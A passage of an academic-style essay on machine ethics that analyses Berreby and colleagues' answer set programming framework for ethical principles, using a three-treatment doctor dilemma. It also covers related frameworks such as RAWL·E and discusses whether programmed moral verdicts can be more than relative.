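Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, offer a much fuller encoding, also in answer set programming. They object that earlier programs often had the moral answers built in. One of these prohibited intentional killing, for example, but its programmers had to specify which actions were intentional killings. Berreby and colleagues want the program to work out such things from a description of the situation. They divide the task among four models:

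1. The **action model** contains the initial situation, the available actions, and the conditions and effects of each event. It simulates what would happen after each action.
2. The **causal model** traces which events led to which others. One event is a consequence of another if the earlier one brought about a condition that the later one needed.
3. The **model of the good** rates events as good or bad by the rights they violate or respect, or by the values they display. It can also give them numerical weights.
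4. The **model of the right** applies ethical principles and classifies each action as permissible or impermissible.

Together they form the framework:

$$F = \langle A, C, G, R \rangle$$

The first two models contain no ethics. A consequentialist principle needs all four models because it defines the right in terms of the good, while a purely deontological principle does not need the model of the good. Berreby and colleagues thus classify duties under the right again, as Ross and most other philosophers do.

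The weight of each good or bad effect is the number of people affected, multiplied by a weight for the group they belong to and a weight for the value or right at stake. An action's total is the sum of its good effects minus the sum of its bad ones.

### A doctor with three treatments

Berreby and colleagues test eight principles on one dilemma. A doctor can give a group of 100 patients one of three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease:

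| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

With Gamma, 30 of the 50 cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

The doctrine of double effect is the most instructive of the eight principles. In simplified form, the code is:

```
forbidden1(A) :- bad(A).
forbidden2(A) :- causes(A,E1), causes(E1,E2), bad(E1), good(E2).
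forbidden3(A) :- total(A,N), N < 0.
permitted(A)  :- action(A), not forbidden1(A),
                 not forbidden2(A), not forbidden3(A).
```

The first rule forbids an action that is bad in itself. The second forbids an action whose bad effect leads to a good one, and the third forbids an action that does more harm than good. The rules permit any other action.

The doctor's only value is helpfulness. A cure displays helpfulness and a death displays its opposite, and all patients have equal weight. Giving a treatment is not bad in itself, so the first rule does not apply. Alpha's total is 15 − 20, or −5, so the third rule forbids it. Beta's total is 5, and its deaths do not cause its cures, so it is permitted. Gamma has the highest total, 20, but the second rule forbids it because, in the causal model, the treatment causes 30 deaths and those deaths cause 30 cures. An act utilitarian, who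 considers only the totals, would choose Gamma.

(The printed version of the third rule refers to the cost-benefit principle by a slightly different name from the one used to define it. A solver running the code exactly as printed would therefore never apply the rule, and would permit Alpha. The published results show what Berreby and colleagues intended.)

Here the program derives that Gamma's deaths are a means, whereas in the murderer example someone had to enter the verdicts of double effect by hand. It represents intention less well. Berreby and colleagues reason that using an event as a means amounts to intending it, which covers intended means but not intended ends. If a doctor gave Beta because he wanted 25 patients to die, the events would be the same and the program would still permit the choice. They acknowledge that they handle intention only implicitly.

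The requirement of a sufficiently grave reason is also weak in this encoding. The example gives a death the same weight as a cure, so 30 cures justify 25 deaths. Many people would want many more cures per death, especially if the patients could have lived with the disease.

Berreby and colleagues then replace helpfulness with a right to life and change nothing else. In their theory of rights, any event that involves people without violating a right is good, so a patient whose condition does not change counts as much as one who is cured. The published formula now gives totals of 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma. Act utilitarianism now selects Alpha, the treatment that cures the fewest people, and double effect permits both Alpha and Beta. The difference comes entirely from the definition of the good.

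### Where the encodings go wrong

The same program has a rule for Kant's requirement to treat people as ends. It forbids any action that has an effect involving people if that effect is not the action's aim. The rule forbids all three treatments, because the doctor aims to cure and some patients die.

This rule confuses means with side effects. Gamma uses the patients who die as a source of organs, which is what Kant's formula is about. Alpha also kills people, but their deaths are a side effect. Even a treatment that cured 30 patients and left 70 unchanged would fail, because the program treats remaining unchanged as an event that involves people, and the doctor did not aim at it. But an assassin who aims to kill one person and affects nobody else would pass.

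Rautenbach and Keet's analysis of the trolley problem has a similar flaw. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one worker. According to their analysis, a Kantian agent would not divert it, because that would treat the worker as a mere means. But diverting the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty, so the worker's death does nothing to save them. A Kantian might have other reasons not to divert the trolley, but this one does not seem to apply.

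The code for rule utilitarianism also simplifies the theory. Berreby and colleagues describe the theory as choosing the rule that would have the best consequences if most people followed it. Their code instead adds up the totals of the listed actions that fall under a rule and forbids those actions only if the sum is negative, without comparing the rule with any alternative. All three treatments fall under the rule of giving uncertain cures. With helpfulness as the doctor's value, their totals add up to 20, so the program permits Alpha, even though Alpha kills more people than it cures.

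Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is one of many possible translations. Because the rules are short and explicit, a reader can find these problems and fix them. For instance, one could change the Kantian rule to check for harm that serves as a means, as the rule for double effect already does.

### What the framework could give a judge

Berreby and colleagues intend their framework for judging other agents as well as for choosing one's own acts, although their demonstration involves only one agent. A judge like Robin could use it to trace what another agent's act led to and whether any harm was a means to something else. He would also get a separate verdict from each principle, so he could report that an act was permissible under one theory but not another.

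Some principles assess each action on its own, while others compare it with the alternatives. Robin can find that Little John broke a code of conduct if he knows only what Little John did and what resulted, but to fault him under act utilitarianism, Robin must also know what else Little John could have done.

The framework does not represent the judged agent's own view of the situation, but the substitutions of Cointe and colleagues could add it. Suppose a doctor gave Alpha believing that it cures 15 patients in 100 and kills only 5. A judge could run the simulation once with the true figures, which give a total of −5, and once with the doctor's figures, which give 10. The cost-benefit principle forbids the treatment on the true figures but permits it on the doctor's, so the difference comes from the doctor's mistake about the facts.

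A judge would also need to distinguish causing a wrong from enabling someone else to commit it. If Robin unlocks a gate and a thief then chooses to enter and steal, the theft counts as a consequence of Robin's act, since the open gate was one of the conditions for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some deontologists hold that a person who merely enables someone else to do evil does not cause it. Agents in a multi-agent system constantly create opportunities for one another, so a judge without this distinction could blame nearly everyone.

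### Newer principles

More recent research goes beyond the usual theories. Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, reports a survey that found 21 normative principles in computer science research. She and her colleagues also built agents called RAWL·E, which learn social norms while applying maximin, a principle from Rawls that gives priority to the worst off. In simulations of berry harvesting, societies of these agents were fairer, had higher welfare and developed more cooperative norms than societies without the principle. A second design, PriENE, combines several principles in each agent. Societies of PriENE agents were fairer and more sustainable than those that used a single principle.

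These results show how well the principles work, not how faithful they are to their sources. Rawls proposed his principles for the basic institutions of a society, and warned that they might not suit private associations or smaller groups. He defended them as what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. An agent that helps the hungriest harvester uses the formula without that argument. The formula may be an excellent rule for sharing berries, but the evidence for that comes from the simulation rather than from Rawls's theory.

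Charisi and colleagues think programmers can implement general moral guidelines only in a reduced form with one clear interpretation. The table shows what remains of each theory in the frameworks. A dash marks anything the work described here does not model.

| Framework | Virtue | Duty | Consequences | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cointe and colleagues | Acts that promote a value, without motive or lasting character | Lists of forbidden acts, without Kant's test | Acts identified by their effects, without totals or probabilities | Verdicts filled in by hand |
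| Berreby and colleagues | — | Codes of conduct, and a faulty version of Kant's rule about means | Five principles, most with numerical totals, but no probabilities | Means found by tracing causes; intended ends missing |
| Wyner and colleagues | — | — | Minimum levels for each value, without totals | — |
| Rautenbach and Keet | — | Kantianism and divine command theory, described in a standard format | Utilitarianism and egoism, in the same format | — |
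| RAWL·E, described by Woodgate | — | — | Priority to the worst off | — |
| Govindarajulu and colleagues | Traits learned from admired agents, without motive | — | Total utility over time, used to define admiration | — |

### Whether verdicts can be more than relative

Two judges that encode the good and the right differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same act. Cointe and colleagues accept this because they treat every verdict as relative to the knowledge used to reach it.

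Part of this relativity is harmless. Ross distinguishes whether an act is right from whether the agent is to blame for it. If I do what seems to be my duty on the available evidence, and later learn that something else would have been right, I was wrong about my duty but not blameworthy, provided my motive was good. This distinction can explain Robin's two verdicts on Little John's gift to Peter. If Peter was rich, the gift may not have been the right act, but Little John's belief that Peter was poor may excuse him. The verdicts are compatible because one concerns the act and the other concerns Little John's blame.

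Obligations that bind only some people can still be objective, so judging a physician by the duties of physicians is not relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents, who have special obligations to their own children.

The dependence on the judge's own moral rules is the controversial part, but it makes the rule in dispute easy to find, and it means a designer does not have to build one morality into every agent. Woodgate points out that reasonable people disagree about morality, and that a system with a single moral doctrine may impose it on people who reject it.

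Rautenbach and Keet imagine a kitchen robot whose obese owner asks for another batch of chocolate muffins. A robot that follows egoism on the owner's behalf bakes them. A utilitarian robot refuses because of the cost to the health service. Since either decision will annoy somebody, Rautenbach and Keet propose that designers make it easy to switch between theories. Easy switching suits a kitchen robot better than a judge, because a wrongdoer such as Prince John would choose a theory that approves of his own conduct.

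The main objection is that such a verdict shows only that two agents disagree, not that one of them has acted wrongly. When Robin's program classifies Prince John's tax on Paul as unethical, this shows only that the tax is not among the acts recommended under Robin's rules and principles. Prince John's program classifies the same tax as ethical, and both programs are working correctly. Wyner and colleagues likewise say that two agents disagree when one's values allow it to accept something and the other's do not. But a person who says that it is wrong to tax a starving man usually means more than that their own rules forbid it. Ross certainly did, because he regarded prima facie duties as objective facts, comparable to the truths of geometry.

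One reply is that a conclusion can depend on premises and still be true. A surveyor's estimate of a field's area depends on measurements, but it is still right or wrong about the field. Likewise, if Robin's moral rules are true and his reasoning is sound, then the tax really is wrong. This is a good answer to anyone who infers relativism from how the program works, but it does not show whose rules are true. Ross believed that mature people can recognise the basic duties by reflection, but admitted that he could only ask doubters to reflect again, which might not change Prince John's opinion.

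Agents could instead judge by rules they all accept. Rawls describes a well-ordered society in which everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others do too. This gives people a common point of view for settling their claims against one another. If Prince John had accepted a rule against taxing the poor, Robin's verdict would mean that John had broken his own commitment, not just that Robin disagreed with him. But actual societies seldom agree to this extent, as Rawls recognised, and a group can also agree on bad rules.

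A third possibility is to apply several theories and see whether they agree. If an act fails under all of them, the verdict does not depend on choosing one. When they disagree, counting votes would be hard, as the eight principles of Berreby and colleagues show. When the doctor values helpfulness, Beta and Gamma each pass four of the eight and Alpha passes three. Five of the eight are consequentialist, so the count partly reflects which principles the programmers chose to write. The count also includes the faulty Kantian rule. The same problem applies to the language model prompted with five moral outlooks, since someone had to choose the five.

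Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium seems to be the best reply. It starts from moral judgments we are very confident in, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, and compares them with general principles. Where they conflict, we revise the principles or even the confident judgments until they fit together. The method doesn't require any principle to be self-evident.

A designer could apply this method to Robin's rules, which do not class robbing Marian as immoral. Most people are more confident that robbing a friend is wrong than that Robin's rules are complete, which is a reason to revise the rules whether or not another agent in the system objects. The method also counts against Prince John's view that taxing the poor is moral, although it might not persuade him. The program cannot make these revisions itself because its only judgments are those its rules produce. People would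 have to supply the test cases and decide what to change.
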